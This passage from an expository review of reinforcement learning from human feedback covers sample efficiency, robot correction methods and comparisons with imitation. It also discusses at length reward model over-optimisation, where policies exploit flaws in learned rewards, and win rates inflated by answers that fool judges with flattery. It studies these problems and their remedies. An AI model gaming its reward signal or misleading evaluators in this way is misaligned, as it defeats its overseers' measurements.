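The second task was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top. Nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty trials, and Knox and Stone set aside each person's first agent as practice. They compared the rest with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned to do well over three trials and the other over twenty. On average, the human-trained agents beat the version tuned for three trials throughout. They beat the version tuned for twenty trials for the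 first five trials and performed about as well as it after that.

Results depended heavily on the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers beat both versions of Sarsa(λ) throughout, while agents taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-trial version. Some of this gap must be luck, since Knox and Stone picked the two groups by their results. Programming skill does not seem to explain the gap, because the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as or slightly better than the other fifteen.

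These counts exclude the preparation for both methods. Each trainer had already trained one agent, and Knox and Stone had tuned Sarsa(λ) with a search that tested different settings over fifty or more rounds. Still, the results on both tasks support the claim that a live trainer gets an agent to a decent policy in fewer trials.

They also show that the method that learns fastest at first may not reach the highest performance. Whether early speed or peak performance matters more depends on how difficult or risky each trial is. A computer can easily play 3,000 games of Tetris, so the genetic algorithm is clearly the better choice there. If each trial risked wrecking a real car, a mediocre policy after three trials would be far more useful than an excellent one after 3,000.

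### Feedback as evidence about the right action

A TAMER agent ignores the task's own score, so it cannot improve once the trainer stops. One remedy is to learn from both the score and the trainer. Researchers usually did this by converting "right" and "wrong" into bonuses and penalties, but then someone has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) found that the best value depended on the task and on how reliable the teacher was. It proposed treating feedback as evidence about which action is correct instead of converting it into points.

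Their method needs one number about the teacher, the consistency $C$, which is the probability that a label is correct. For each action in each situation, the agent counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones. If the difference is $\Delta$, the probability that the action is a good one is

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With a teacher who is correct 80% of the time, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. With a teacher who is correct 55% of the time, three "right" labels give only 65%. A teacher who is correct 50% of the time is guessing, and the probability stays at 50% however many labels they give.

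The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience. Suppose it can move up or down, and its experience so far gives probabilities of 60% for up and 40% for down. The 80% teacher has marked "down" as right once, which gives 20% for up and 80% for down. The products are 0.12 for up and 0.32 for down, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 27% and 73%. In a situation the teacher has never labelled, the feedback gives every action the same probability, so the agent relies on its own experience.

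Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, over 300 games. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the agent's result without a teacher and 1 is the best possible result. With a perfect label after every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while the best rival method scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only 55% of the labels were correct, policy shaping still scored 0.21 and 0.16. But with perfect labels after only a tenth of the actions, it scored −0.01 and 0.02, so the teacher made almost no difference. This is odd, since one perfect label carries much more information than ten that are barely better than guesses. The results do suggest that saving trials can require a very attentive teacher.

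The teacher in these tests was a program. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the same idea with 26 people, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The agent then played 1,000 games guided by those labels. Its average score was 462 on one board and 413 on another, compared with 426 and 354 without a teacher. An agent learning alone eventually finds the best policy on these boards, so the higher averages mean that the taught agent found it sooner. This is good evidence that a few minutes of human time can save trials, at least on a very small board.

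People even did better than a simulated teacher whose policy always won. The simulated teacher's labels produced averages of 444 and 372. It followed only one winning strategy and marked other good moves as wrong, whereas people approved of several strategies. People were silent about 30% of the time, and how they understood silence affected the results. When Cederborg and colleagues told some of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, their labels produced averages of 447 and 371, about the same as the simulated teacher's.

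### Comparisons save human time more than practice

Both of these approaches require a person to judge a large share of what the agent does, which is impractical if the agent needs hundreds of hours of practice. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by training a reward model on human comparisons and using it to score the rest of the agent's behavior. They used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took from about 30 minutes to five hours of human time per task.

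As with the backflip, the saving was in how much play people had to watch. Each agent practised for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours at 15 steps a second. The 5,500 comparisons each showed two 1.7-second clips, for a total of just over five hours.

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents directly on the true game score, and agents trained with human labels generally learned no faster. On Seaquest and Q*bert, even with error-free labels from a program, agents learned more slowly than with the true score. This is expected, because the reward model only approximates the score and takes time to become accurate.

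The driving game Enduro was an exception. An agent making random moves rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom scores. Human annotators tended to prefer clips showing progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from before it had passed any cars. It outscored the agent trained with the same algorithm on the true score. Something similar happened with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, whose annotators were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Comparisons can therefore save trials if annotators reward useful intermediate steps that the coded reward omits or gives too little weight.

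Longer clips were more informative per label but less informative per second of video. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues chose that length to get the most out of each minute of human time, rather than out of each label.

Human labels were generally less useful than perfect labels generated by a program. On most Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer program-generated labels. On the robots, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a program-generated one, except on Ant, where it was more useful.

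Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, went after two sources of waste in this method. One is the start of training, when the agent moves at random and annotators have to choose between two clips of aimless twitching. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any human input, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s$ is the robot's current state and $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th most similar state it has visited, so the reward is larger when the robot is further from states it has already visited. After 10,000 steps with this reward, the robot moves in a variety of ways, which makes the annotator's first comparisons informative.

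The other source of waste is discarded experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from each batch and then discard it. Algorithms that store experience and learn from it repeatedly need far fewer steps, but the stored rewards become outdated whenever new labels change the reward model. PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards after each reward model update, so the agent can keep learning from all its past experience.

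With 1,400 labels from a program, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method fell short of an equivalent agent trained on the true reward, even with as many as 2,100 labels. With PEBBLE, the Hopper robot also learned a backflip from 50 human comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. The comparisons used one-second clips, and none of PEBBLE's human experiments took more than an hour. Neither study scored the backflip, so the results don't prove an eighteenfold reduction in labels for flips of equal quality.

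PEBBLE reduces the number of trials, but mostly because its learning algorithm reuses experience. The same algorithm needs just as few trials with a coded reward, so the reduction doesn't come from the human labels, which specify the task.

### Choosing which question to ask

A developer can also save labels by choosing more informative comparisons for annotators to judge. Comparing two nearly identical answers gives the reward model almost no information. The 2017 system tried to avoid this by training three reward models and asking about the clips on which they disagreed most. The results were mixed, and on some tasks this method did worse than choosing clips at random. Lee and colleagues found that asking about uncertain cases helped on a difficult task with a four-legged robot but not on two easier ones.

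A team at Google DeepMind has had much more success with language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma. They compared their algorithm with *offline* RLHF, which collects every label on answers from the starting model, then trains the reward model and then the policy. Their algorithm differs in three main ways.

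**Online updates.** The algorithm collects labels in batches of 64 and updates both the reward model and the policy after each batch, so the next labels are for answers from the updated policy. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, as DPO does, but could not get competitive results.

**A small positive nudge.** For a pair of answers $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model estimates the probability $p$ that a rater would prefer $y$. The policy then makes $y$ more or less likely in proportion to

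$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Without the last term, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of +0.2, and the competing answer gets −0.2. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.05, the pushes would be +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy learns slightly more from good answers than from bad ones. Without this term, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but also slowed progress. A separate penalty, similar to the usual KL penalty, keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions.

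**An estimate of uncertainty.** Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting values. All of them train on the same labels. They come to agree about the kinds of answers that the labels cover and continue to disagree about the rest. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers, which make 120 possible pairs. The algorithm asks about the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most:

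$$(y_*, y'_*) = \arg\max_{y,\,y'} \mathrm{Var}_{Z}\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x, Z)\,\big]$$

where $Z$ stands for one of the 100 networks and $\mathrm{Var}_Z$ is the variance across them.

Choosing pairs by variance differs from choosing close calls. Suppose all 100 networks give the first answer of a pair a 50% chance of winning. The variance is zero because they all predict an even split among raters, and another label would change little. Now suppose half of the networks predict 10% and the other half 90%. The average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth. PEBBLE's preferred rule, which selects pairs with an average prediction near 50%, could pick either pair.

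In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

This algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. If we assume each label took a minute, human time would fall from about 3,330 hours to 333. The saving would be smaller if informative pairs took longer to judge, and there would be none if they took ten minutes each. Informative pairs might also be quicker to judge, since it is easier to choose between two different answers than between two versions of the same one.

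The experiment cannot settle this, because it had no human raters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had learned from real human feedback, made all the choices. Asghari and colleagues argue that its preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. But the simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the reward model in training assumes, and made no errors from fatigue or misreading. The same simulator also judged the finished policies. The tenfold saving is a strong result for learning from this kind of rater, but it could well be smaller with human raters.

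Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving by extrapolating from curves fitted to their results, with one million labels achieving as much as one billion would in offline RLHF. Their largest offline run used 200,000 labels, so one billion is 5,000 times more than they tested. At a minute each, a billion labels would take nearly 17 million hours, which no developer would pay for. The projection is better read as a sign that offline RLHF gains very little from extra labels.

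The new algorithm cut human labelling effort by 90% but reduced trials, which here are complete answers, by only about 20%. According to its published description, it generates about 32 answers per label, sixteen for the query being labelled and sixteen for further training. Offline RLHF generates about four. For matching results, this works out at roughly 640,000 answers with the new algorithm and 800,000 with offline RLHF.

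### Correcting a robot by hand

Reducing trials matters more on physical robots, where practice is slow and can break things. The most successful approach of recent years uses human corrections. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot learn and takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake.

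Preparation takes little human time. The operator spends about five minutes collecting images of success and failure to train a model that recognises when the robot has finished the task. The model gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, each taking perhaps ten seconds.

During training, the system keeps one store of everything that happens and another of only the demonstrations and the operator's corrections. The learning algorithm draws equally from both, so a correction influences learning much more than an ordinary movement does. The operator steps in often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against regularly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the robot then overestimates how well it is doing on its own.

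Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, compared HIL-SERL with SERL, the same approach without corrections, and with their own system, AutoSERL, which makes corrections automatically. On six robot tasks, they measured how long HIL-SERL and AutoSERL had to train before the robot succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts. They trained SERL for as long as AutoSERL had taken, then tested it.

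| Task | Human corrections: minutes to 50/50 | Automatic corrections: minutes to 50/50 | No corrections: successes after the same time as automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 6 | 8 | 20/50 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0/50 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 48 | 33 | 0/50 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 60 | 25 | 6/50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 70 | 35 | 0/50 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0/50 |

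Three rows compare training with and without human corrections over roughly equal times. After eight minutes of training on the power plug, the robot with corrections succeeded every time and the robot without them never did. The results were the same for the drawer after 45 minutes, and similar for the USB plug. On the three hanging tasks, the robot with corrections trained for longer, so those comparisons are not fair. All the tasks started from fixed positions, which makes them easier than they would be in a home or factory. Even so, the corrections saved a lot of robot time on real hardware.

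Corrections do not have to be very good to be useful. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Their action was better than the one the robot was about to take in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. But they tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and getting it moving again may be useful even if the movement is clumsy. The timing of a correction is also informative. Some systems ignore what the operator does and penalize whatever the robot did just before the operator took over.

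HIL-SERL needs an operator present throughout training, so the robot's 237 minutes across the six tasks also took about four hours of a person's attention, in addition to the demonstrations. The operator controls the robot for only part of that time. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this share on five other tasks, from picking up an aubergine to folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, a person controlled the robot for 34.3% of its steps on average, and for nearly half of them when folding the towel.

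UniIntervene reduces that share by predicting how close the robot is to success. If the prediction stops rising for a while, the system steers the robot towards a promising situation from its record of earlier corrections. Human control fell to 14.6% of steps, which would cut the time at the controls in an hour of training from about 21 minutes to 9. The success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%, with 20 test attempts per task.

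The operator still has to watch the robot for the other 51 minutes in case it does something the system cannot handle. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a later version, says that earlier systems leave the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to step in. It hands those decisions to software but still lets a human take over as a safety measure. Working hours therefore fall by less than corrections do, unless one person can watch several robots at once.

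AutoSERL goes furthest in removing the operator. A person demonstrates the task once and marks two points on the path. If the robot strays more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path, the system guides it back, and if it gets stuck near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The guidance switches off once the robot succeeds with few of these corrections. As the table shows, training took no longer than it did with human corrections on five of the six tasks, and about half as long or less on two of them. People still marked each attempt as a success or failure by hand. Recovery from a single demonstration also works only if the robot fails in fairly predictable ways, and Liu, Yu and colleagues expect it to work poorly on tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

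## Does human feedback produce better policies?

An agent's learning speed is a poor guide to the quality of its final policy. Tetris agents trained with TAMER, for example, learned within three games but then stayed far below the level of the best automatic players. Supporters who say that human feedback produces better policies may mean that it makes training possible when nobody can write a reward function for the task, that it works better than a hand-written reward function, or that it works better than imitating human examples.

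Experiments provide good support for the claim that human feedback can train policies for tasks that have no hand-written reward. Where a good hand-written reward exists, training on it usually produces policies as good as those trained on human feedback, or somewhat better. Human feedback has clearly outperformed imitation, but the experiments that showed this also used more human labour for feedback than for demonstrations.

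### Training without a reward function

Besides the backflip, Christiano and colleagues trained two other new behaviours. They taught Half-Cheetah, another simulated robot, to move forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. In the driving game Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to keep level with other cars, although the game rewards overtaking. The agent stayed almost exactly level for much of each trial but did worse when the background changed.

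In *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared clips of a simulated walking robot on five attributes, including speed, stride and how human the walk looked. The resulting policy accepts a target for each attribute. When the researchers changed the targets every 200 steps, the robot's speed and torso height changed to match.

As with the backflip, none of these behaviours had an independent score, but it is easy to see from a video whether a robot is moving on one leg. The claim that nobody could have written a reward function is less convincing, because OpenAI's hand-written one for the backflip worked to some extent. Human feedback makes such tasks much easier to specify, which is a smaller benefit than making them possible.

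### Competing with hand-written rewards

Christiano and colleagues also tested human feedback on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions. They scored the agents with those same functions, which favours agents trained on them, because those agents were trained to maximise exactly what the test measures.

On the simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the coded reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 error-free labels from a program, agents did slightly better than with the coded reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the reward model was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward later. They had removed a penalty for large motor forces from these tasks because annotators cannot see force in a video. Leaving out that penalty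 would be a serious omission on a real robot, since large forces wear it out.

The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on labels from a program came close to the performance of agents trained on the coded reward on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually on Seaquest and Q\*bert, but never on Space Invaders or Breakout. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

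Enduro was the clearest win for human feedback. But DQN, a different learning algorithm, did about as well when trained on the ordinary game score, so the human labels mostly made up for a weakness in the algorithm Christiano and colleagues used. Each result with human labels also comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger comparison with about 100 paid annotators who had no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. The agents learned from recorded behaviour rather than by trial and error. The researchers scored the recordings either with each task's reward function or with a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons. In the table, robot scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and the ranges cover two reward model designs.

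| Task | Hand-written reward | Crowd comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (average of 9 datasets) | 81.6 | 69.1–73.3 |
| Maze navigation (average of 6) | 57.2 | 55.9–56.1 |
| Robotic hand (average of 9) | 59.4 | 49.3–54.1 |
| Driving: cruising (success rate) | 71% | 62% |
| Driving: left turn (success rate) | 53% | 70% |
| Driving: cut-in (success rate) | 85% | 80% |
| Boxing (game score) | 78.2 | 64.5 |
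| Breakout (game score) | 79.9 | 33.5 |
| Enduro (game score) | 196.9 | 191.5 |
| Pong (game score) | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| Q\*bert (game score) | 11,013 | 11,302 |

Yuan and colleagues call the crowd's results competitive. That seems fair for most of these tasks but generous for Breakout, and the difference on Q\*bert is well within the variation between runs. The choice of learning algorithm could matter more than the source of the reward. The robot results above used an algorithm called IQL. With another common algorithm, CQL, policies trained on the hand-written reward scored 78 on walking and running, compared with 50 to 56 for those trained on crowd feedback. On the robotic hand they scored 2, compared with 40 to 42, because training on the hand-written reward mostly failed.

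The driving results are the most informative because the test measured success rather than reward. The hand-written driving reward combined eight factors and took expertise to design. Averaged over the three driving tasks, policies trained with that reward succeeded 70% of the time, while those trained with non-experts' comparisons succeeded 71% of the time.

Rewards for text are harder to write by hand. Summarisation researchers long relied on ROUGE, a formula that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) generated many summaries of each text and kept the one with the highest score. When they scored summaries with ROUGE, quality peaked after fewer summaries, and at a much lower level, than when they used a reward model trained on human comparisons. Human feedback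 has a clear advantage here because ROUGE is a poor measure of quality.

### Competing with imitation

The same experiment is also a well-known test of human feedback against imitation. Stiennon and colleagues first trained models to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written for about 123,000 of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries from hired annotators and used them to train these models further with RLHF. To test each model, annotators chose between its summary and the one by the post's author.

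Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, and those from an imitation-only model ten times larger 43% of the time. They also gave top marks to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback, compared with 20% of those from an imitation-only model of the same size and 23% of those written by the Reddit authors.

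Annotators preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries partly because they were longer. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the feedback-trained model's lead over the model trained by imitation. After a correction for length, annotators still preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own about 65% of the time.

Imitation training can fall short because it raises the probability of the exact words in the example, so it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a synonym. It also teaches a model to reproduce bad examples along with good ones.

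But the experiment did not compare equal amounts of human work. Annotators spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues say the expense kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Reddit users wrote the example summaries for free, so some of the improvement may have come from paying people to be careful.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) came closer to a fair test because they paid for demonstrations too. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and then ranked four to nine model answers for each prompt. In the final test, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations.

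In a more famous result, annotators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. But InstructGPT was also trained on demonstrations and GPT-3 was not, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from that of imitation. The same limitation applies to the finding that, when a task required the model to use only a given text, InstructGPT models invented details 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% of the time.

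Reinforcement learning also made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. Even this test did not compare models trained with equal human labour, since InstructGPT started from the imitation-trained model and added all the rankings.

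### What preference training adds to newer models

Those two studies predate several generations of models, but preference training is still a standard stage of language model training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF as the dominant method of alignment and credits verifiable rewards with large improvements in step-by-step reasoning.

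*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives scores before and after DPO for Tülu 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters that had completed its imitation stage. DPO raised its average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Its score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 31.2 to 42.6. The largest increase, from 12.2 to 36.1, was on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers. One coding score fell slightly, from 86.2 to 84.4. The average over the ten benchmarks other than AlpacaEval still rose by a little over four points, so the improvement was not limited to the scores given by a judging model.

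However, people did not choose the preferred answers that produced these gains. In each pair, the preferred answer came from a model with three billion parameters and the rejected one from a related model with 1.5 billion. The larger model tends to write better answers, and learning from that difference was enough to improve a model bigger than either. This result shows that comparisons can add a lot after imitation, but not that humans have to make them.

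The examples a model imitates also still affect its results after preference training. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared Llama models trained on three different collections of examples. The collection that gave the best results after imitation also gave the best results after DPO, so preference training didn't make up for weaker examples. The study also warns that preference-training methods need different kinds of data, so the methods are hard to compare cleanly.

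### When the score rises and quality falls

All of these results depend on stopping training at the right time. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak. Annotators preferred the summaries from light training to the originals. With heavier training, the summaries got worse even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with annotators' preferences.

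Mapping this over-optimisation in detail with people would require a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true measure of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the gold reward during training.

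Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. The first, reinforcement learning, changes the policy. The second, *best-of-n* selection, leaves the policy unchanged but samples $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from the number of answers: $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - (n-1)/n$.

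The gold reward $R$, measured from the starting policy's average, closely followed one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. Gao and colleagues estimated both from their data, separately for each method.

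Suppose that for best-of-n, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The gold reward is 0.75 at $d = 1$ and peaks at 1 when $d = 2$. It is back to 0.75 at $d = 3$ and falls to zero at $d = 4$, where the selected answers are no better than the starting policy's. Reaching the peak means choosing from about 147 answers per prompt, and reaching $d = 4$ means choosing from about 24 million. In general, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ would double both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$.

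Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This successful prediction makes the curve more convincing than one fitted after all the results were known.

With the same illustrative numbers, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a distance of about 20 and returns to zero at about 55. But reinforcement learning also has to move much further from the starting policy to achieve a given improvement, so these larger distances don't make it safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the smaller reward model's score rather than distance, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

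Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops being useful. Random error in the reward model does not explain the fall. Suppose the score equals true quality plus noise, both follow a bell curve, and the noise varies as much as quality does. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average, so quality still rises.

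Gao and colleagues found that a policy that had moved a given distance from its starting point earned the same gold reward with or without a KL penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, which raises doubts about the standard practice of using one. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

### How far to optimise with a given number of labels

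Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, measuring quality as the share of comparisons they won with GPT-4 as the judge. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

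Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped but could not find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The most that any policy can gain over the starting policy is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

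where $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. The second term appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers, and even the best of these is only so much better than average.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and training much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels. The peak gain grew almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels. A 500-fold increase in labels raises that quantity by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, so the square root is less certain than the general finding that extra labels bring rapidly diminishing returns.

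The formula also suggests that developers should optimise harder as they collect more labels, with $K$ growing as the logarithm of the number of labels. For best-of-n, a developer with ten times as many labels can safely choose from roughly ten times as many answers. A smaller increase wastes some of the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this on human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

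### Remedies for over-optimisation

Developers can collect fresh labels as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. If the reinforcement learning curve starts again with each new reward model, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, four rounds would raise the gain from about 4.2 to 7.7. Gao and colleagues derived this formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. In later simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable method, although it left less room for optimisation.

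Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose two reward models give one answer scores of 3 and 1, and both give another answer 1.8. The first answer has the higher average, but its quality is much less certain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score that takes this into account:

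$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and the average is over the possible values of the reward $r$. At $\beta = 1$, the disputed answer scores about 1.57, so the answer that scores 1.8 ranks higher. A very large $\beta$ gives the ordinary average, and a very small one gives the lowest score from any reward model.

Combining reward models cautiously works only if they make different mistakes. According to the review of earlier experiments in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), such combinations can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when labels are noisy. Reward models with the same pretraining (the initial, general training on text) tend to make the same mistakes. But even models with separate pretraining share some errors, and a policy can exploit those without causing the models to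 disagree.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do not need several reward models. They assume that the learned reward has a known correlation $r$ with the true one on the starting policy's behaviour, and they train the policy for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. The true improvement, in standard deviations, is then at least

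$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

where $G$ is the improvement in the learned reward and $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance from the starting policy. With $r = 0.8$, $G = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, the policy is sure to improve by at least 0.2. If it moves further for the same score, so that $\chi^2 = 5$, the guarantee drops to −0.4 and the policy could be worse than when it started.

In tests on five tasks, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that only penalised distance. Its main weakness is the assumption about $r$, because developers cannot measure the correlation without having the true reward.

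Liu, Sun and Zheng use the term "reward hacking" only when the policy ends up worse than it began. In the earlier best-of-n example, quality starts falling at $d = 2$, but the policy is worse than it began only beyond $d = 4$. A developer who only checks that the new policy beats the old one could therefore miss a lot of over-optimisation.

### The limits of win rates

A stand-in for human preferences also leaves out the annotators' mistakes, and Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their experiments. Most studies of language models measure success by the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the new policy's answer. If the same answers fool both the judges and the annotators, as Casper and colleagues expect, the win rate will be misleadingly high.

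Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project whose annotators liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. The annotators had preferred summaries that copied a lot of the original text, so the model learned to copy. For their own study, Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback. Annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. This agreement makes the win rate a better measure of what the researchers wanted, but not an independent one.

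For InstructGPT, the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and did most of the judging. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The model had evidently not just learned the first group's quirks. But the second group came from the same companies and could easily share the first group's biases, such as a preference for flattery or for confident mistakes. The evaluation criteria were somewhat more independent of training, because contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

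A developer who looks only at win rates can also miss losses on public benchmarks. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed text prediction into the training to reverse those losses, the contractors' preferences hardly changed.

Replacing the human judges with a model makes testing cheaper but does not remove the circularity. The 2026 Gemma experiment, which used a single simulated rater, has this problem. For a similar reason, the large gain on AlpacaEval 2 in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* is weaker evidence than the smaller gain on MATH. The model that judges AlpacaEval 2 may favor the same kinds of answers as the models that wrote the training pairs, whereas MATH problems have correct answers that do not depend on the judge.

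Readers' preferences are a large part of what makes a summary or a joke good, so a win rate among new readers is a sensible test. A win rate is much less adequate for judging a medical answer or a computer program, where developers need a measure they did not use in training, like the hidden game scores in the Atari experiments.

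## Does human feedback make an agent's goals easier to understand?

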